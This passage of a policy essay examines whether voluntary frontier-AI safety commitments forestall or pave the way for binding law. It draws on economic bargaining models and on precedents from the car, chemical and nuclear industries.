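# Voluntary AI safety commitments and binding regulation: whether they complement or replace each other

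## Voluntary commitments, binding rules, and two meanings of "substitute"

Since July 2023, the largest companies building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, have promised governments that they will test their models for dangerous abilities, publish safety policies and let outsiders check some of their work. Over the same period, the European Union and some US states have legally required similar conduct, but the US Congress has passed no such law. People disagree about whether the promises help bring about laws or take their place.

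In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). If a company already has outsiders testing its models, does a law that requires testing add anything? And does the testing make legislators less likely to pass that law?

### The terms

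A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety conduct that no law required a company to make. In the best-known example, seven companies made a set of promises to the Biden administration on 21 July 2023. One promise, in the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), was to do internal and external red-teaming, in which staff and outsiders deliberately try to make a model misbehave or find out what harm it could help with.

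A frontier safety framework is a company's own document setting out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In a typical clause, a company might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it will not release the model until safeguards prevent this. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one example. Sixteen companies undertook to publish such a framework in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They also agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy the model at all. But each company decides where its thresholds lie, with input from governments "as appropriate", so a lax framework could still satisfy much of the Seoul commitments.

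An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, or of whether its safeguards hold. For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the US Commerce Department, might test whether a model can break into a computer network. Agreements announced in May 2026 allow CAISI to test models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

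An audit is an outside check of whether a company does what a stated standard, or its own policy, requires. The auditor might check whether the company ran the tests its framework requires and whether anybody acted on the results. A model can do well in every evaluation while an audit finds that the company skipped half of its own procedure. In practice, people often don't distinguish between the two terms. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, for example, six companies agreed to work with an external "auditor or evaluator" to check whether their controls operate as intended, which is an audit by the definitions above.

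A binding rule applies whether or not the company agrees, and a public authority can investigate and penalise a breach. The EU's AI Act is the clearest example. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) points out that the Accord has no legal force, but companies that signed it face fines of up to 3% of global turnover if they breach the Act.

Some instruments are hard to classify as voluntary or binding. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), binds federal agencies but directs them to build a voluntary framework. Developers who join can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order also states that nothing in the section on the framework authorises a mandatory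 licence. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which took them out of public use. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to do so. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes from these events that the framework is voluntary "in name only".

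The Center is an advocacy think tank and a critic of the administration, and the order of events does not prove that OpenAI acted out of fear. But the case does show a weakness in the definition. A company's freedom to refuse is a matter of degree when the government asking for a promise can also take its product off the market.

### The functional question and the political question

A voluntary commitment can be a "substitute" for a law in two senses. In the functional sense, the commitment makes a company behave as a law would make it behave. In the political sense, politicians accept the commitment in place of a law, so a law becomes less likely to pass, or is weaker if it does.

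Functionally, much depends on details that a headline promise leaves out. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* observed that the 2023 signatories already red-teamed their models, and that the promise did not specify what the testing would involve or who would do it. A company could therefore keep its promise without changing anything. The 2023 commitments also covered only models more powerful than any then released, and the red-teaming regime was for major public releases, so it did not cover a model that a company used only in-house.

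A promise also covers only the companies that make it, and a company that made one promise can decline the next. Microsoft and Amazon joined both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments. Yet Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting at which Trump unveiled the Accord and did not sign it, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported. Even a company that follows a voluntary framework faithfully may fall short of a statute on the same subject. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #12*, a law firm's comparison of the AI Act with the White House commitments and several international frameworks, describes them as a helpful starting point for some of the Act's duties but often not enough for compliance. (The EU's later Code of Practice is a different case, since its purpose is to let companies show that they meet the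 Act.)

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) adopts from political theory an account of accountability with three conditions: somebody can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification for it, and that body can impose consequences. An outside evaluator with employee-level access largely meets the first condition, and may partly meet the second if the company has agreed to answer the evaluator's objections. But the evaluator normally cannot impose consequences, such as fining the company or stopping a release. A law requiring tests would therefore add something even at a lab that already admits testers, and more at a lab that does not.

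Making voluntary commitments binding would not necessarily make them last longer. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers. Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*. A statute is harder to undo than an executive order, but a later legislature can repeal it.

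The political question can have a different answer from the functional one. Suppose a lab promises outside testing of every model before release while a Senate committee is drafting a bill to require such tests. If the lab keeps its word, and the testers find a serious flaw that the lab then fixes, the committee may decide that the problem is in hand and drop the bill. The promise then achieves what the law would have achieved at that lab, but it also prevents a law that would have covered a rival that had promised nothing. If the lab instead skips the tests to meet a launch date and a newspaper finds out, the promise has produced no testing, but the scandal may get the bill passed.

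The outcome can also be better or worse than this. A lab that keeps its promise may give the committee a working procedure to copy, which makes the bill easier to write and cheaper to comply with. But if a lab breaks its promise and nobody notices, the promise may still reassure the committee, and then the public gets neither the tests nor the law.

The texts of the commitments give some idea of what the signatories wanted people to expect, but they do not settle which of these outcomes is likely. The 2023 companies intended their commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, agreed in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence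 Companies* (2023), adding that the step had to lead to binding regulation. Three years later, the Accord treats legislation only as a possibility, saying that as technology evolves, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The signatories add that they will carry out the controls whether or not anyone requires them to.

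### Forestalling and federal preemption

Voluntary action forestalls a law when it reduces demand for the law before any legislature has passed it. People sometimes describe this by saying that a company's promise "preempts" regulation. In US law, however, preemption means that a valid federal statute can override a state statute on the same matter, even one already in force, because federal law is supreme over state law.

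Forestalling has no legal effect, so a legislature that drops a bill because companies have made voluntary commitments can take it up again at any time. By contrast, a state whose AI law Congress has preempted cannot restore it by passing it again. Congress would have to change the federal law, or a court would have to read that law more narrowly. A voluntary commitment also cannot preempt a law by itself, since signing the Accord is no defence for a company that breaks a California statute.

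The two effects can still work together. Members of Congress might cite voluntary commitments as a reason states don't need their own AI laws, and then vote for a federal statute that overrides those laws and puts little in their place.

### Why the political effect is hard to measure

Researchers cannot directly test whether a voluntary commitment prevented a law, because they cannot observe which laws would have existed without it. They cannot observe, for example, what would have happened in 2023 without the White House commitments. The same events also tend to lead to both commitments and bills. An alarming incident makes voters want a law and gives companies a reason to offer commitments. A correlation between the two is therefore weak evidence about which affected the other.

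The lack of a law can also lead companies to make voluntary commitments. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan an industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), modelled on the self-regulator of US brokerage firms. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the labs had first wanted federal oversight. If that is right, the lack of a federal scheme helps to explain the voluntary one. SAFA might still prevent a law later.

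There are two reasonable readings of whether the voluntary commitments of summer 2023 slowed US legislation. Mondaq's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* (2023) reported that legislators were still gathering information and were "not close to enacting a national AI law", which suggests there was little to forestall. But VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* noted that the commitments came just before a Senate effort, planned for the autumn, to move towards consensus on legislation, which they could have slowed. Biden's order, with its testing and reporting requirements, followed in October, which counts against the idea that the commitments ended all appetite for binding rules. No statute followed, and the order was revoked after a change of president that had far larger causes than the seven companies' commitments.

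Drafts are one kind of evidence that can narrow the range of plausible answers, because they show a rule that somebody was ready to adopt. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the order of June 2026 was a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump had been due to sign on 21 May and rejected hours beforehand. A different order was therefore within reach, and we partly know what it was. The reported reason for the change was an objection from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, so there is little ground for crediting a company promise with stopping the earlier draft.

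Statements by the people involved are easier to find but less reliable. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists the White House commitments among the existing building blocks of a federal safety framework. That fits the view that voluntary commitments help bring about laws, but a company could use the same list to argue that most of the work is done. A legislator's statement that they dropped a bill because of a voluntary commitment is better evidence because it concerns their own decision, although the stated reason may be a pretext.

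The same companies made promises in Washington and came under a statute in Europe, but EU institutions were already negotiating a draft of the AI Act when the companies made those promises in 2023. Comparing the two jurisdictions therefore shows little more than that promises to one government need not stop another from legislating. Older industries offer longer records, with voluntary programmes that ran for decades beside proposed and enacted laws. Researchers can also run experiments in which only some participants read about a company's promise, then ask all of them whether they support regulation. Such an experiment isolates the promise's effect on opinion, but a bill can fail for other reasons.

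The functional question is easier to study. Researchers can compare what companies did before and after signing, or compare signatories with non-signatories. Neither comparison isolates the effect of signing, because careful companies may be more willing to sign, but published test reports, frameworks and incident records provide evidence of what companies did.

### The main instruments, July 2023 to December 2026

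These instruments are worded similarly but differ more than that suggests in who checks compliance and what happens after a breach. The companies that made commitments in 2023 promised testing carried out "in part by independent experts", according to the accompanying White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The Accord provides for an outside auditor or evaluator, but not one appointed by the government, and sets no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The White House chose not to publish the terms of the federal review framework of August 2026, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The latest dates come from a meeting on 3 December between officials and the Accord's signatories, reported in CNA's *US administration officials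 met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Date | Instrument | Who is bound | Who checks | What follows a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | White House commitments (voluntary) | Seven companies at first; others joined later | The companies, partly through independent experts | No legal penalty |
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order (binding) | AI developers subject to its testing and reporting requirements | Federal government | Nothing since January 2025, when Trump revoked the order |
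| May 2024 | Seoul commitments (voluntary) | Sixteen companies at first; others joined later | The companies, which explain what part outsiders play | No legal penalty |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force (binding; duties start in stages) | Among others, providers of general-purpose models in the EU | For those models, the European Commission's AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of global turnover |
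| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Providers that sign | AI Office | No separate fine; the AI Act's duties still apply |
| September and December 2025 | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (binding; New York's duties start in 2027) | Large frontier developers | State authorities | Civil penalties |
| May 2026 | CAISI testing agreements (voluntary) | Companies that sign | CAISI | No statutory penalty |
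| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 (voluntary for developers) | Federal agencies; developers only if they take part | Agencies; the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered" | The order sets no penalty for developers |
| 12 June 2026 | Export controls on two Anthropic models (binding) | Anthropic | Commerce Department | Penalties under export-control law |
| August 2026 | Federal review framework (officially voluntary) | Developers that take part | Federal government | Terms not public |
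| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord (voluntary) | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | An internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee | Not legally enforceable |
| 3 December 2026 | Dates for carrying out the Accord (voluntary) | The Accord's signatories | As above; auditor due by 31 December, board review by 31 January 2027 | Not legally enforceable |

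## Why a company offers commitments when a law is threatened

Economists developed the theory of voluntary commitments in the 1990s, mostly for factories that agreed to cut pollution while a legislature was considering a pollution law. In their models, a company weighs the cost of a commitment against the cost of the law it might otherwise face. The models differ mainly in whether the company has to satisfy a regulator who could ask for a law or citizens who would campaign for one.

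### Bargaining with a regulator

In the model of Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, a regulator and a company negotiate a voluntary programme. If they agree, no law follows. If they don't, the legislature passes a law with probability p. Let Cv be what the programme costs the company and Cm what the law would cost it. Refusing costs the company p × Cm on average, so it accepts if

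Cv ≤ p × Cm

Suppose a law requiring outside tests of every model would cost an AI lab $100 million, and the lab thinks it has a 40% chance of passing. The lab would then be willing to spend up to $40 million on a voluntary programme to prevent the law. That money may buy more than 40% of the testing the law would require, because a company that chooses its own methods can usually get the same result for less.

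The regulator also has a minimum, since it won't accept a programme that does less for the public than taking a chance on the law. An exercise in *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, lecture notes on Charles Kolstad's textbook *Environmental Economics*, shows both limits for a cement firm. Each unit of pollution the firm cuts costs it 20 under a law and 10 under a voluntary agreement, and a cut of *a* units is worth 100*a* − *a*² to the public. (The question prints *a*²/2, but the answers fit *a*².) The best law would require a cut of 40 units, because each further unit would cost more than it is worth.

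If the law has a 50% chance, the firm expects it to cost 0.5 × 20 × 40 = 400, so it would agree to cut up to 40 units at 10 each. The regulator would settle for as few as 10 units. A cut of 10 has a net benefit of 800, which equals a 50% chance of the law's 1,600. The same arithmetic for other probabilities gives:

| Chance of a law | Smallest cut the regulator would accept | Largest cut the firm would accept |
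| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 16.3 | 60 |
| 50% | 10 | 40 |
| 25% | 4.7 | 20 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 8 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

If the chance of a law were 75%, the firm would agree to cut more than the law would require. The regulator would want a cut of only 45 units, the best amount given the lower cost of voluntary cuts, and could get it once the chance of a law exceeded about 56%. This matches a result in Segerson and Miceli's earlier working paper, *Voluntary approaches to environmental protection* (1997), that with one firm some agreement is always possible and that a strong enough threat makes the ideal amount possible but does not guarantee it.

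As p, the probability of a law, falls towards zero, the most the company will concede also falls towards zero. The two sides can still sign an agreement when a law has a 1% chance, but it will require very little beyond what the company already does. Slaughter and May observed that the 2023 signatories already red-teamed their models. We would expect this if the companies saw no law coming, although a company might also promise its existing practice for other reasons.

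A company has other motives besides the threat of a law, and Segerson (1998), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*, includes sales, goodwill and liability among them. With no threat and no subsidy, a firm in her model still acts if the extra sales and goodwill, plus the reduction in damages it expects to pay, are worth more than the measure costs. But she points out that when the harm falls on third parties instead of customers, the market doesn't make the firm bear it. For example, a bank buying an AI model will pay for tests of whether the model leaks the bank's data, but it has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the model would help a stranger make a pathogen. The threat of a law therefore matters most for dangers to third parties, which are mainly what frontier safety frameworks cover.

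Companies can also change p, the probability that the law passes. Glachant (2004) points out in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* that Segerson and Miceli take this probability as given, while some later economists let it fall as companies lobby against the law. If the lab above spent $5 million on lobbying and cut the probability from 40% to 20%, it would accept a programme costing no more than $20 million. Judging how much a company's promise is worth therefore requires looking at its lobbying as well.

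When several companies face the same threat, each would prefer that the others act to avert it. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants a total of 16 and will tax both firms if they miss that target. If both cut to 8, each earns $96. If one cuts to 6 and the other stays at 10, the first earns $84 and the second $100. Under the tax, each would earn $64. A firm whose rival is already making the cuts therefore gains by doing nothing, and a firm whose rival refuses is better off making all the cuts itself than paying the tax. The result is that one firm makes all the cuts needed to meet the target.

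Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord but, like the idle firm, would share any relief from legislation that the six signatories win. Free-riding does more damage in AI than in pollution control, because one firm's extra pollution cuts make up for another's missing ones, while extra tests on one lab's model do not make a rival's untested model safer.

### Giving citizens less reason to campaign

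Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model the threat of a law as coming from citizens, who must organise and pay to get one, rather than from a regulator. Companies can prevent a campaign by improving their conduct just enough that citizens no longer find a law worth the effort.

Suppose a law would be worth 50 to the public, and lobbying for it costs 20 and succeeds with probability 0.6. Lobbying then brings in 0.6 × 50 = 30 on average, or 10 after costs, so the public lobbies. If companies voluntarily deliver protection worth v, the law would add only 50 − v, and lobbying would bring in 0.6 × (50 − v) on average. Once v is above about 16.7, this is less than the cost of 20, and the public stops lobbying.

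The promise forestalls the law completely, and the companies have no reason to deliver much more than 16.7. The public gets less protection than it could have expected from lobbying (16.7 against 30), but it saves the 20 that lobbying would have cost, so its net payoff is higher (16.7 against 10). If each unit of protection costs the companies 1, they also gain, because they pay 16.7 instead of an expected 30.

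This is the best theoretical case for accepting a promise in place of a law. Thomas Lyon, who developed the model with two coauthors, defends it in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article in the magazine *Regulation*. He argues that the public is unlikely to be harmed because citizens who find the voluntary action inadequate can still lobby with the resources they have saved.

### Where the assumptions fail for AI

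The public gains in the example because the people who lose some protection also save the cost of lobbying. With AI, many of the people at risk are third parties. Suppose a foreign public of the same size would benefit just as much from the law but cannot lobby for it. Its expected protection falls from 30 to 16.7 and it saves nothing, so it loses 13.3, twice what the domestic public gains. A pandemic started with a model's help would cross borders, so an agreement that suits American voters and companies could still leave the world as a whole worse off.

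The public also has to know what companies actually deliver. If companies claim to deliver 17 and the public believes them, it stops lobbying whether or not the claim is true. If the real figure is below 10, the public would have done better to lobby. Inspectors can measure a chimney's emissions, but outsiders have a much harder time finding out whether a lab tested a model before using it in-house, or how hard the testers tried to make it misbehave.

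Finally, the protection has to last. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and withdrew the promise in 2025, as the policy writer Peter Wildeford recounts in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. Lyon would answer that citizens can lobby again, but lobbying may have become harder. If their old coalition has broken up and the industry has more money to spend against them, lobbying might now cost 35 while the expected gain is still 30. Nobody would then lobby, and the public would have neither the promise nor the law.

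Glachant puts broken promises into the bargaining model. His regulator can't enforce the agreement and can only respond to a breach by asking for the law later. The company therefore keeps its promise only if

cost of the promise ≤ δ × (cost of the law + cost of lobbying over it)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the company cares about later costs. Suppose the law and the lobbying would together cost 100. A patient company with a δ of 0.9 keeps any promise that costs up to 90. A company with a δ of 0.3 keeps promises that cost up to 30, and it may sign one costing 80 with no intention of keeping it, just to delay the law. A lab that expects the next two years to decide who leads the industry would have a low δ.

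A legislature should not always refuse promises from impatient companies. In Glachant's model, Congress is open to lobbying, so the law it passes may be weak. If companies are impatient and Congress is hard to lobby, the law is the better choice, because it would be strict and the companies would probably break their promise. If companies are impatient and Congress is easy to lobby, the promise can be the better of two poor options. With patient companies the pattern reverses, because the prospect of a strict law makes them keep a promise, and there is no such prospect when Congress is easy to lobby. The promise does not achieve the ideal amount of protection in any of these cases.

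### How a promise can bring a law closer

In the worked example, the chance that lobbying succeeds stays at 0.6 whatever the companies do. But voluntary practice could raise it by showing legislators that the measures work. Suppose companies deliver 17, just enough to stop the lobbying, and the chance of success then rises to 0.7. Lobbying now brings in 0.7 × 33 = 23.1, which is more than it costs, so the campaign resumes. To stop it, the companies would have to deliver more than 21.4. Whether a promise forestalls a law or helps it along therefore depends on whether the fall in what people still want from a law outweighs the rise in their chance of getting it.

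Voluntary commitments might make a binding law more likely, partly because they give legislators a template. Wildeford points to aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices and technical standards through industry associations, and these later became the foundation of federal rules. He expects AI to follow a similar path. Companies first write internal policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and then agree on broader goals with governments, as at Seoul. Methods that work become best practice. If too few companies follow them, or they prove inadequate, legislators can make them compulsory and add to them. He thinks this trial period is valuable because it is hard to write good rules for a technology before anyone has tried them.

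Common industry practice can have legal effects even before a legislature acts. When courts decide whether a company was negligent, they often look at what similar companies do, so skipping a safety test that most labs run could count against a lab. This weakens the objection that a promise binds only those who make it.

Wildeford himself doubts there is time for AI to follow aviation's path. Aviation had decades to turn practice into rules, while AI capabilities can change greatly in two or three years, and an industry can't learn from an accident that nobody survives. He also expects competition to push companies into cutting corners, and so concludes that voluntary commitments probably have to become binding. Aviation's history also shows only that rules followed voluntary practice, not that they came sooner or were stricter because of it. Legislators who use companies' existing practices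 as a template may also leave out whatever the companies found too expensive to try.

Voluntary practice can also lower the cost of complying with a law and show legislators that the cost is low. Once one lab has worked out how to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, others can copy the method for less than it cost to develop. Lyon's article in Regulation describes how this worked with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol called for a 50% cut in production by 1999. After new evidence of damage in March 1988, the largest producer, DuPont, volunteered to stop making CFCs by 1999. By June 1990 governments had changed the protocol to require a complete phase-out by 2000, and DuPont's decision got much of the credit. In Lyon's view, regulators may find such a signal more credible than lobbying because the company has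 committed to bearing the cost.

DuPont also stood to gain. CFCs had become a low-margin commodity, and the company was well ahead in developing alternatives, so a ban moved customers to a market where it was strong. A company that has already paid for safety measures often has a similar reason to want a law. If one lab spends $30 million a year on testing and its rival spends nothing, a law requiring each to spend $35 million would cost the first lab an extra $5 million and the rival an extra $35 million. The first lab should support the law if it would gain more than $5 million in business from the rival's new costs. This may be partly why some AI companies have drafted their own bills.

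A law that a company wants for this reason isn't necessarily a good one. The CFC phase-out had large environmental benefits that probably outweighed any loss of competition. But Lyon warns that a regulator who favours a domestic firm might adopt standards that hurt consumers and do little for the environment. An AI company could press for a rule that requires its own testing method even if a cheaper one would work as well.

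Lyon also argues that an industry acting together is usually trying to protect itself from regulation, while a firm acting alone is more often seeking an advantage over its rivals. If this holds for AI, joint promises such as the 2023 White House commitments are more likely to forestall a law, and a single lab's costly policy is more likely to lead that lab to support one. This is a rough guide at best, because a lab can sign a joint promise and still want its rivals regulated.

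### A race in which companies can choose to be bound

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a different kind of model to examine whether developers racing each other would agree to be careful at all. In the model, two developers compete for a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and time, or skips them and moves faster by a factor s. If a developer that skipped precautions wins, a disaster wipes out its gains with some probability.

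With a large prize, two reckless developers do better than two careful ones if s × (1 − risk) is greater than 1, where s is how many times faster a reckless developer works than a careful one. When s is 1.5, this holds if the risk of disaster is below about 33%. Above about 78%, developers learn to be careful without rules. Rules are needed between those figures, where both developers would do better if both were careful but each is tempted to rush.

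Before the race, the developers can commit to taking precautions. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and a developer that then breaks it can be slowed down as a penalty. Han and colleagues compare five strategies:

| Strategy | Willing to commit? | Conduct in the race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Committed and careful | Yes | Careful if the other commits, reckless otherwise; never punishes |
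| Committed punisher | Yes | The same, but punishes a partner that breaks its word |
| Cheat | Yes | Always reckless |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always reckless |
| Careful loner | No | Always careful |

In a simulated population of 100 developers who tend to copy whichever strategies earn more, open risk-takers dominate when risk is low. Committed punishers take over in the lower part of the middle range, and careful loners do at higher risks. The punishers succeed because they are careful only with a partner who has also committed, so a developer that refuses to commit can't get ahead of them by rushing.

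Han and colleagues compare voluntary commitments with a rule that punishes all recklessness, whether or not the developer promised anything. Where punishment is effective and requires little of the punisher, this rule makes developers careful even when risk is low, which Han and colleagues count as over-regulation. Where punishment is less effective, recklessness remains common across much of the middle range of risk, and adding the option to commit reduces it. The results are similar when an outside institution, rather than the other developer, does the punishing.

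Despite the paper's title, these commitments are voluntary only in that developers choose whether to make them, and those who break them face a penalty. The 2023 White House commitments had no such penalty, so a company could behave like the cheat in the table and risk only its reputation. Even in the model, cheats appear when punishment is weak. The result therefore supports a scheme that companies may choose to join but that can penalise members for breaking their commitments.

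The paper's idea of over-regulation also depends on the assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. At a 30% risk, two reckless developers earn about 5% more than two careful ones, so recklessness counts as better for everyone in the model. If a disaster also hurt people outside the race, even fairly modest harm would outweigh that 5%, and punishing all recklessness could be right at risks far below 33%. The main results come from races between two developers, although the authors expect the same pattern with more.

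Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could make such commitments enforceable. For example, two labs might agree that if either skips an agreed test, it must delay its next release by three months. They would still need someone who could detect a skipped test, and a court or other body that could enforce the delay.

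## What voluntary programmes did to regulation in other industries

In the bargaining models, companies offer more when a law looks likely, and citizens may stop asking for one once companies improve. Some older industries have run voluntary programmes long enough that we can compare them with these predictions. A programme can forestall a law, but it can also prepare the way for one by producing methods and evidence that legislators use later, or strengthen one by helping a regulator enforce it. The same programme can do more than one of these at different times.

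### European carmakers' promise on carbon dioxide

In 1998 ACEA, the European carmakers' association, promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2008. According to DieselNet's guide to the agreement, *EU*, this was 25% below the 1995 level, and the interim target for 2003 was 165 to 170 grams. The Japanese and Korean associations promised to reach 140 grams by 2009.

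The carmakers made this promise under a mild threat of law. In its 1998 paper on the deal, the European Commission cited its own undertaking to consider binding legislation if the talks with ACEA failed. It also raised the possibility of legislation if the carmakers later missed the target, according to CORDIS's *ACEA commitment in compliance with competition rules*, a notice from the EU's research information service. Governments supplied public data on emissions, so everyone could see how the carmakers were doing. The figures from 2000 onwards come from the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010):

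| Year | ACEA average (g/km) | Promised (g/km) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | 186 | |
| 2000 | 170.4 | |
| 2003 | 163.7 | 165–170 |
| 2006 | 160.8 | |
| 2007 | 158.1 | |
| 2008 | 153.4 | 140 |
| 2009 | 146.2 | |

By 2003 ACEA had beaten its interim range, so the promise seemed on track. Over the next three years, however, the average fell by only about 1 gram a year, when the carmakers needed nearly 5. By 2008 they had delivered a little over 70% of the promised cut. (The Commission allowed them a 0.7% correction for a change in the test, worth only about 1 gram.) The Japanese and Korean carmakers came closer, with averages of 143.6 and 142.8 grams in 2009.

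In February 2007 the Commission announced that it would propose a law, and the European Union adopted *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* in April 2009. It set a fleet average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and a target of 95 grams from 2020.

The Regulation also gave each manufacturer its own target. The European Commission (1999) had recommended only that ACEA's members reach 140 grams "collectively", so no single company was responsible for the result. In 2009 Fiat's new cars averaged 130 grams and Daimler's 167, but Daimler had broken no promise of its own. Under the Regulation, a manufacturer that misses its target pays €5 per car for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram. A company that sold a million cars in 2015 and was 5 grams over its target would owe €235 million.

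The voluntary promise probably did more to prepare this law than to prevent it, although it may have delayed it by several years. According to its preamble, the Regulation builds on an established system for measuring and monitoring emissions, which the EU had set up in 2000 and used to track the carmakers' progress. In *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), the campaign group Transport & Environment says that recognition of the promise's failure inspired the binding targets. The group wanted strict targets, so it had reason to stress the failure, but the order of events fits its account. The length of any delay is harder to judge, because in 1998 the Commission had undertaken only to consider legislating.

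Emissions fell faster once a law was coming, by 4.7 grams in 2008 and about 7 in 2009, but other possible causes weaken the evidence that the law was responsible. Transport & Environment also credits record oil prices and new taxes on high-emission cars for the efficient models of 2008, and the Commission thought the recession and government scrappage schemes may have contributed to the fall in 2009.

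### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The carmakers had a numerical target, whereas the US chemical industry's programme mostly set procedures. After a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the public turned against the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, ten principles and six codes that every member had to follow.

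The codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not require any results. One code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet this by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

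King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used data from 1987 to 1996 from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which US factories must report their toxic emissions. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and counted a facility as dirty for its kind if it reported more than predicted. This prevents a large pesticide plant from looking badly run just because of its size and what it makes.

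Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members, as were large, well-known companies. From 1990, members improved more slowly, relative to their sectors, than non-members did. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme began, while non-members improved faster than before.

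When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the negative effect of membership was no longer statistically significant, so their results don't establish that membership made companies worse. This second test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it provides little evidence about founding members. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would make them look dirtier. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme did not speed up members' improvement, and they suggest that it may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it.

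Political effects are harder to establish. Nick Basta, writing in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, mentions the view that the programme began as a way "to head off an avalanche of regulation". If that was the aim, the programme had limited success, because Congress amended the Clean Air Act a year later to require controls on 189 toxic air pollutants. King and Lenox suggest that the programme could also help a weak company, which could point to its membership after an accident as evidence that it had followed accepted practice.

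In the early 2000s the association replaced the codes with a new management system and required outsiders to verify members' security measures, according to an industry reply quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Compliance and auditing became mandatory. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. Outside checks make it harder for a company to join and then do nothing, but they don't by themselves show that emissions fell faster. The 2000 study covers only the years before the change.

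The study does show how a binding rule can support a voluntary programme. Responsible Care did not publish the results needed to compare members with non-members. Outsiders could compare them only because a law required factories in both groups to report their emissions.

### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

The US nuclear industry's programme also followed a disaster, but it had real inspections from the start. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the companies that ran US reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants. INPO grades each plant and tells the industry's chief executives how the plants compare. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the operators' belief that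 an accident at one plant could ruin all of them.

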